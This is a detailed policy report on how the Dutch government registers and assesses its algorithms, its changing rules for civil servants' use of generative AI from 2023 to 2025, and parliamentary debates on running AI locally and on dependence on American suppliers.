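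One objection is that openness can help people cheat. Vermeer himself asked whether the tax authority would have to show evaders how it checks them. Kathmann accepted that the authority could keep some details secret, as long as people knew that an algorithm had selected them. Six Dijkstra said that the GDPR already requires the government to tell people when an algorithm plays a part in a decision about them, but that the government almost never does. He hesitated to add new legislation when compliance with the existing law was so poor, although he was preparing a bill to set a standard for risk-profiling algorithms.

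Szabó left open whether to impose a legal duty. He planned to take stock around the summer of 2025 and then choose between legislation and other means. He was sceptical of legislation because of his experience with digital accessibility, which he had debated as a member of parliament twenty years earlier. A law had followed in 2018, after years of naming and shaming, but government services were still not properly accessible. He concluded that a law does not always make organisations listen. That is a fair warning against relying on a law alone, but fourteen years of persuasion before the law had also achieved little.

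Senators asked Szabó about a French law that, as they described it, requires authorities to tell people when they base a decision on an algorithm, and to explain in plain language how it contributed and which data it used. They said a decision loses its validity if this notice is missing. Such a rule would give an agency a strong reason to be open, whereas a missing entry in the Dutch register has no effect on a decision. In his reply of 6 May 2025, published by the Eerste Kamer, Szabó said he was still analysing responses to a public consultation that had covered the French law. He resigned four weeks later without deciding on either proposal.

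The senators also doubted that citizens could find the register. Kathmann had told Szabó in January that only 9% of Dutch people knew what it was. Asked about a publicity campaign, Szabó said that his ministry was discussing with other public bodies how best to inform people.

### After Szabó

His successor, Eddie van Marum, considered a legal duty "not (yet)" opportune in a letter of 9 September 2025 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He wanted to turn the algorithm framework into standards that independent IT auditors could check. The leaders of a public body would then have to account to their elected council or a similar board for the auditor's findings. He had also asked the central government's audit service to examine whether the register's entries were complete and of good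 quality.

This approach could uncover faults that a simple duty to register would miss, such as an entry that is accurate but gives very little information. However, it depends on standards that did not exist yet, and it leaves publication voluntary in the meantime.

Van Marum reported that the register had grown from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to 1,000. Valize had quoted a newspaper's cautious estimate of 16,000 government algorithms. If that is right, about 6% were in the register by September 2025. The number registered has probably risen since then, but it is unclear how complete the register is now, or whether the ministries met their target for the end of 2025. Some may have had nothing to do to meet it, as the finance ministry's figures suggest. Ministries that report meeting the target have also decided for themselves which of their systems count as high-risk.

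The rules on human rights assessments are also still partly voluntary. In 2022 ministries agreed to assess how new high-risk AI systems would affect human rights. They can use the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), developed by Utrecht University, or a similar tool. When senators asked Szabó for a single government-wide instrument, he pointed to the algorithm framework and recommended the IAMA, but did not make it compulsory. One organisation in the court's survey had found the IAMA unsuitable for its system and used its own framework.

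On 18 December 2025 Van Marum told the senate in another letter that his ministry was exploring how to make such assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He promised to report the outcome before the end of 2026.

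## Generative AI in government and dependence on foreign suppliers

Central government had already come close to requiring a human rights assessment for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, as ChatGPT does. In December 2023 Van Huffelen told ministries and other central government bodies to complete an algorithm assessment, such as the IAMA, before each use of the technology, along with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or a shorter pre-scan. On 22 April 2025 Szabó replaced her instructions with a government-wide position that let each organisation choose its own method.

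### The provisional position of 2023

Van Huffelen's letter, published by the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, based the rules on whether the government had a contract with the supplier. A contract allowed the government to set terms for the data that officials typed in; otherwise it had to accept the supplier's public terms or not use the tool. In principle, central government bodies therefore could not use uncontracted tools such as ChatGPT where this risked breaking the law, unless supplier and user could both show that they complied.

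Officials had first drafted a blunter rule, that the government should discourage online generative AI for the time being unless suppliers met the legal requirements. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, repeated this rule in its advice, *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023). By then, a quick survey of eight government organisations had found that many civil servants were already experimenting with such tools.

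Van Huffelen wrote that her position was not a categorical ban, but many organisations read it as one, which isn't surprising given the many qualifications in its key sentence. In his covering letter of April 2025, Szabó reported that organisations had found the text unclear in places and often too restrictive. When his successor, Van Marum, answered 86 questions from the Tweede Kamer about the new position in August 2025, he added that organisations had considered the DPIA and the IAMA very burdensome for applications with little impact.

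### The conditions of April 2025

The new text from the Interior Ministry (BZK), *Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*, also covers municipalities, provinces, water boards and companies that use generative AI in their work for the government. It applies to individual employees as well as to projects and pilots. Public bodies may buy, develop or use generative AI if they meet five conditions.

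The use must be lawful, but the accompanying guide, the Dutch government's *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI*, says that many models probably do not comply with privacy law. Their developers collected huge amounts of text from the internet, probably including personal data that they had no permission to use. At the time of writing, no European court had ruled on the matter. The guide also says that the training data very likely contain copyrighted work. Van Marum relied on advice from the state's lawyers in 2023 that civil servants do not necessarily break copyright law by using such models. A strict reading of the lawfulness condition could rule out many popular products, and each organisation has to judge this for itself.

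The organisation must also make the technology's purpose sufficiently clear, then analyse the risks with as diverse a group of experts as possible. The position's suggested questions are whether the problem could be solved another way, whether a less intrusive alternative exists, how staff will deal with the technology's limitations, and how the organisation can stop quickly if something goes wrong.

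The fourth condition is that the right people must take part in the decision. Van Huffelen had named the chief information officer and the data protection officer, whereas Szabó lets the organisation decide who they are. Finally, a body that buys generative AI must agree with the supplier on data sharing, how long the supplier keeps the data, and whether it may retrain its models on what users type.

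Civil servants may not use generative AI tools under consumer terms, even individually, because the government cannot make agreements with the supplier under those terms. They may test new systems in a controlled environment if they use no sensitive or confidential data. The government allows for generative AI that is hard to avoid, such as search engine summaries, but expects employees to use it conscientiously.

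The position recommends but does not require applications developed and managed in Europe, partly because some models handle Dutch poorly and partly to avoid unwanted dependence on countries outside the EU. It also gives preference to open models, which give more insight into how they work, provided that openness does not make them less safe. When the committee asked Van Marum why he did not make European products compulsory, he answered that this would be unworkable because the Netherlands and the EU lagged behind in developing them.

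The preferences for European and open models exclude little. Van Marum considered a contracted version of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, to be in line with the position in principle, although it used neither. A separate privacy assessment was a bigger obstacle. The government's supplier managers had found four high risks and advised central government not to use Copilot yet, while they discussed extra measures with Microsoft. The municipality of Breda had begun a year-long trial of Copilot in autumn 2024.

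Public bodies had until the end of 2025 to comply. This transition period appears in an internal memo and a report by Computable, but not in the position itself. It is unclear how many organisations met the deadline.

### A letter to a citizen

Suppose a municipal official uses a consumer chatbot account to draft a letter explaining why the municipality refused a woman's application for financial help, and pastes in her name, income and debts. The supplier may store these details and use them to train its model, which the guide describes as standard for services used without a contract, such as ChatGPT. This could cause a data leak, and if the municipality has no legal basis for sharing the details, it is also breaking privacy law.

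Removing her name would reduce the risk, but the official would still be breaking the rule, because this is ordinary work and not a test in a controlled environment. The guide also warns that the government uses a limited number of internet addresses, so a public AI system could combine many harmless questions from the same address into a profile.

Before the official uses a contracted service, the municipality must decide what the chatbot is for, analyse the risks and agree with the supplier on what happens to the data. Because the letters contain personal data, a pre-scan DPIA is compulsory, and a full DPIA may be too. The official still needs a legal basis for entering the woman's details.

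The draft may look convincing but still give the wrong deadline for an objection, so the official has to check it. The guide recommends that users think of their own answer first, avoid copying the output word for word, and mark generated text they send to citizens. It also rules out using generative AI to make the decision itself.

The guide is not binding, however. Van Marum later wrote that human review before publication was compulsory, citing the guide and Article 50 of the AI Act. But the guide expressly creates no new obligations. Article 50's rule on text concerns text published to inform the public, so the rule probably does not cover a letter to one person. Whether the woman learns that a chatbot drafted her letter depends mainly on the municipality.

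### Less emphasis on risk analysis

In the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota Overheidsbreed standpunt inzet generatieve AI* (2025), a memo of 5 March, officials told Szabó that the new text gave more room for innovation, partly by placing "less emphasis on specific risk analyses" and more on the technology's value. When the committee later asked why, Van Marum replied that the position offered more flexibility but did not put less emphasis on carrying out risk analyses.

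The two statements are compatible if "specific" refers to the DPIA and the IAMA. The same memo lists a thorough risk analysis as a condition, and the DPIA remains compulsory wherever the GDPR requires one, so the change does little to weaken privacy protection. It matters more for human rights, because organisations can now choose their own instrument instead of the IAMA or something similar. The court of audit had already found that some organisations used short checklists.

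Fourteen government research and planning institutes used this freedom because they considered the existing assessments too general and too long for their work. In May 2025 they adopted the RKI-netwerk's *Kader voor waardevolle, verantwoorde en ethische inzet van generatieve AI* (2025). Its risk analysis covers eight themes, including human control, privacy, discrimination and the reproducibility of results. The framework is less demanding than the IAMA but still addresses most of what could go wrong in research.

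The position's main weakness is that nobody enforces it. The committee asked whether an organisation would have to switch off an application it had bought without a risk analysis. Van Marum referred to an earlier answer about the regulators, who supervise compliance with laws, not with a government position. The government was also still arranging supervision under the AI Act.

Szabó gave a similar answer about consumer accounts. He expected civil servants to use free versions less often if employers offered a safe alternative, and said organisations could ask their IT suppliers to block websites. Central government had already blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on work devices. He could not say how many officials still used consumer tools. Offering an alternative probably works better than a ban alone, but without figures the ministry cannot tell whether it is working.

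### The claimed saving of €20 billion

In March 2025 the Boston Consulting Group reported that generative AI could save the Dutch public sector up to €20 billion, and put the gain at the equivalent of 255,000 to 465,000 full-time jobs. Two VVD members asked Szabó what he thought of this, and his reply of 18 April appears in Erkens, Buijsse and Szabó's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025).

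Szabó neither accepted nor rejected the figure. He wrote that there was no clear-cut answer to how much money AI could save, though more efficient processes might lead to considerable savings. He also pointed out that the 425,000 public-sector vacancies the members had cited were the consultancy's forecast for 2033, not a current figure.

He was more careful here than in the January debate, where he had presented automation as a way to save money. He cited research in which people working with AI sometimes became less productive, particularly at tasks that mainly involve making decisions. Most government experiments were recent, and nobody had evaluated their effects yet. He also cited a warning from the court of audit that raising productivity can lower the quality of services.

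Asked whether the conditions for using AI were in order, Szabó said they were well met so far. That was too favourable, since four days later he stated in a published position that the government was still working on better agreements with suppliers. He did not commit to the five areas where the consultancy wanted to start, and said he wanted to direct the choice of priority sectors himself.

The committee raised the subject again in its questions on the position, asking what part generative AI would play in the cabinet's cuts to the civil service. Van Marum answered that it could raise productivity but was not a general solution, and that it could even hinder work that depends on context and human judgement. He also could not quantify the government's use of generative AI, so neither state secretary had much evidence to test the €20 billion figure.

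### Running AI on government computers

An agreement with a supplier limits what the supplier may do with government data, but the data still leave the government's own systems. To avoid this, Six Dijkstra tabled motion 1293 on 20 February 2025, which asked the government to run AI models on its own systems unless this was impossible or there were compelling reasons against it.

Szabó advised against the motion. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Opkomende en toekomstige technologieën*, he called it unworkable because the government did not have enough computing capacity, although it was building more. He would leave the motion to the judgement of the house if he could read it as saying that the government would run models locally when there were compelling reasons. Six Dijkstra replied that this reversed the motion's meaning, and that many small models could already run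 locally. Szabó said he could not promise this for larger models, though the motion made an exception for such cases. Six Dijkstra postponed the vote.

Six Dijkstra, who had wanted a policy, then changed the motion to ask the government to investigate how local AI could become the rule. In the Ministerie van BZK's *Motie appreciatie Six Dijkstra (NSC)* (2025), officials advised Szabó that he could support this version because it served digital autonomy and safe AI. Szabó left the motion to the judgement of the house in a letter of 7 March, and the house adopted it unanimously as motion 1312 on 11 March, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Opkomende en toekomstige technologieën* (2025).

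The inquiry moved slowly. In the same letter, published by the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, Szabó had promised to briefly cover local AI in both the position and the guide. The position does not mention it, but the guide advises organisations to explore models that run offline. It notes that these often approach the quality of well-known online models but require considerable investment in hardware. At the end of August, Van Marum could promise only a progress report in the autumn.

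Some public bodies had already built or tested their own AI tools. Van Marum's list of pilots includes a chatbot that the municipality of Montferland developed and manages itself, keeping the data local. The province of Noord-Brabant tested an assistant, trained locally on the province's own data, that answered officials' questions about nitrogen policy and cited the document and page number for each answer. These examples support Six Dijkstra's point about small models. The province of Zuid-Holland, however, built its safe alternative to ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. This protects the province's data better than a consumer account would, but leaves the province just as dependent on an American supplier.

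### Musk's companies and the American cloud

In the same February debate, Krul of the CDA tabled motion 1295, which asked for an overview of all business relations between the Dutch government and companies linked to Elon Musk. He argued that heads of technology companies were gaining far-reaching political influence in the United States, and that nobody knew how much the Netherlands depended on Musk's companies.

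Szabó advised against this motion too. He said that the government could do business with any company that broke no laws, and that it already tried to avoid depending too heavily on one supplier. This did not answer Krul, who had asked for a list, not a boycott. Krul found it naive that everyone thought it logical to keep civil servants off DeepSeek while the navy fitted its newest ships with Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. He then requested the same information under Article 68 of the constitution, which obliges ministers to inform parliament. Szabó promised to see whether this was feasible, and Krul postponed the vote on his motion. It is unclear whether Krul ever received the list.

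The larger dependence was on cloud services, the computing and storage that organisations rent over the internet, often from American companies. After a debate on 13 March, the house voted on a series of motions about it (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Six Dijkstra and colleagues proposed ensuring that the Dutch digital government could keep running without depending directly on American parties. The VVD's Buijsse wanted guarantees in cloud contracts, and Van der Werf of D66 wanted alternatives to the big American technology companies.

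Szabó largely answered that he could not decide for other ministries whether to move services to American clouds. In a debate on 23 April, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Van der Werf complained that the cabinet admitted the legal basis for sending personal data to the United States was fragile, yet let ministries keep moving services to those clouds. She asked for a temporary stop on new moves of sensitive data. Six Dijkstra said that a majority had asked Szabó to stop unnecessary moves, and that Szabó had replied that the ministries concerned were responsible for them. Six Dijkstra argued that a motion is addressed to the whole cabinet, not to one state secretary.

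Six Dijkstra had also tried to give Szabó's ministry some of the power he lacked. His motion 1294 asked the government to extend the decree on coordination between ministries, so that the interior minister could set rules and requirements to make ministries' information systems more autonomous. Szabó left the motion to the judgement of the house, which adopted it unanimously on 4 March, but a motion does not itself amend a decree. Seven weeks later Six Dijkstra asked how and when Szabó would establish whether the government's chief information officers had enough power under the current rules. He also proposed independent legal advice on how much room the constitution left for shared responsibility.

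Six Dijkstra and Kathmann had written a parliamentary paper on cloud dependence, *Wolken aan de horizon* ("Clouds on the horizon"). The Tweede Kamer voted on the accompanying motions on 10 June, a week after Szabó resigned. It adopted one unanimously and another, by Koekkoek, with the support of the PVV (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota van de leden Six Dijkstra en Kathmann*, 2025).

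### The digitalisation strategy

Szabó's main answer to fragmentation and dependence was to be the Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie (NDS), a digitalisation strategy for all layers of government. In November 2024 he told members that he would present it around the end of the first quarter of 2025. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2024) shows that he was also looking for a way to pay for it. He had just visited Denmark, where, by his account, 40% of digitalisation spending went to central government, 40% to municipalities and 20% to provinces. He also planned to look at Estonia and Belgium.

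Szabó wanted public bodies to act as "one digital government". For generative AI, this meant combining scattered pilots and expanding the successful ones, so that hundreds of organisations did not each develop their own chatbot. It also meant buying together. A small municipality has little chance of changing Microsoft's terms, but a supplier has more reason to negotiate if it could lose the whole Dutch public sector as a customer. He told Krul that autonomy was one of the main themes and that he aimed to make more use of Dutch and European producers.

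Szabó's April letter named AI, data, cloud and digital resilience among the strategy's priorities. By then the strategy was running late. In the debate of 23 April, Valize said the ministry had promised a strategy with seven priorities for that month, but that he was now hearing informally that it would come on 6 June. The cabinet fell on 3 June, and the strategy (NDS) came out after Szabó had left.

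Van Marum kept to its direction. In August 2025 he described support for Dutch, European and open language models as a way to speed up the strategy's work on AI. The government had already invested in a Dutch model, GPT-NL, in 2023. Van Marum was also setting up a "breakthrough facility" where public bodies and companies could develop promising applications for wider use. The ministry had asked a government centre for information security and privacy to work on purchasing terms for AI. These plans could make the preference for European products more realistic, since buyers can only follow it if suitable products exist.

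In February 2026, Aerdts became State Secretary for the Digital Economy and Digital Sovereignty in a new cabinet. Her post is at Economic Affairs, while a different ministry coordinates government IT. Parliament kept pressing for practical steps. One motion in the 2025–2026 session, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, asked the government to check which European alternatives existed before putting critical digital infrastructure out to tender.

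By the summer of 2026, the American export ban on Anthropic's newest models had shown that the United States could cut off access to AI as well as demand data. The supplier agreements that Szabó required cover how a company handles data, but they cannot prevent the American government from stopping that company's service.
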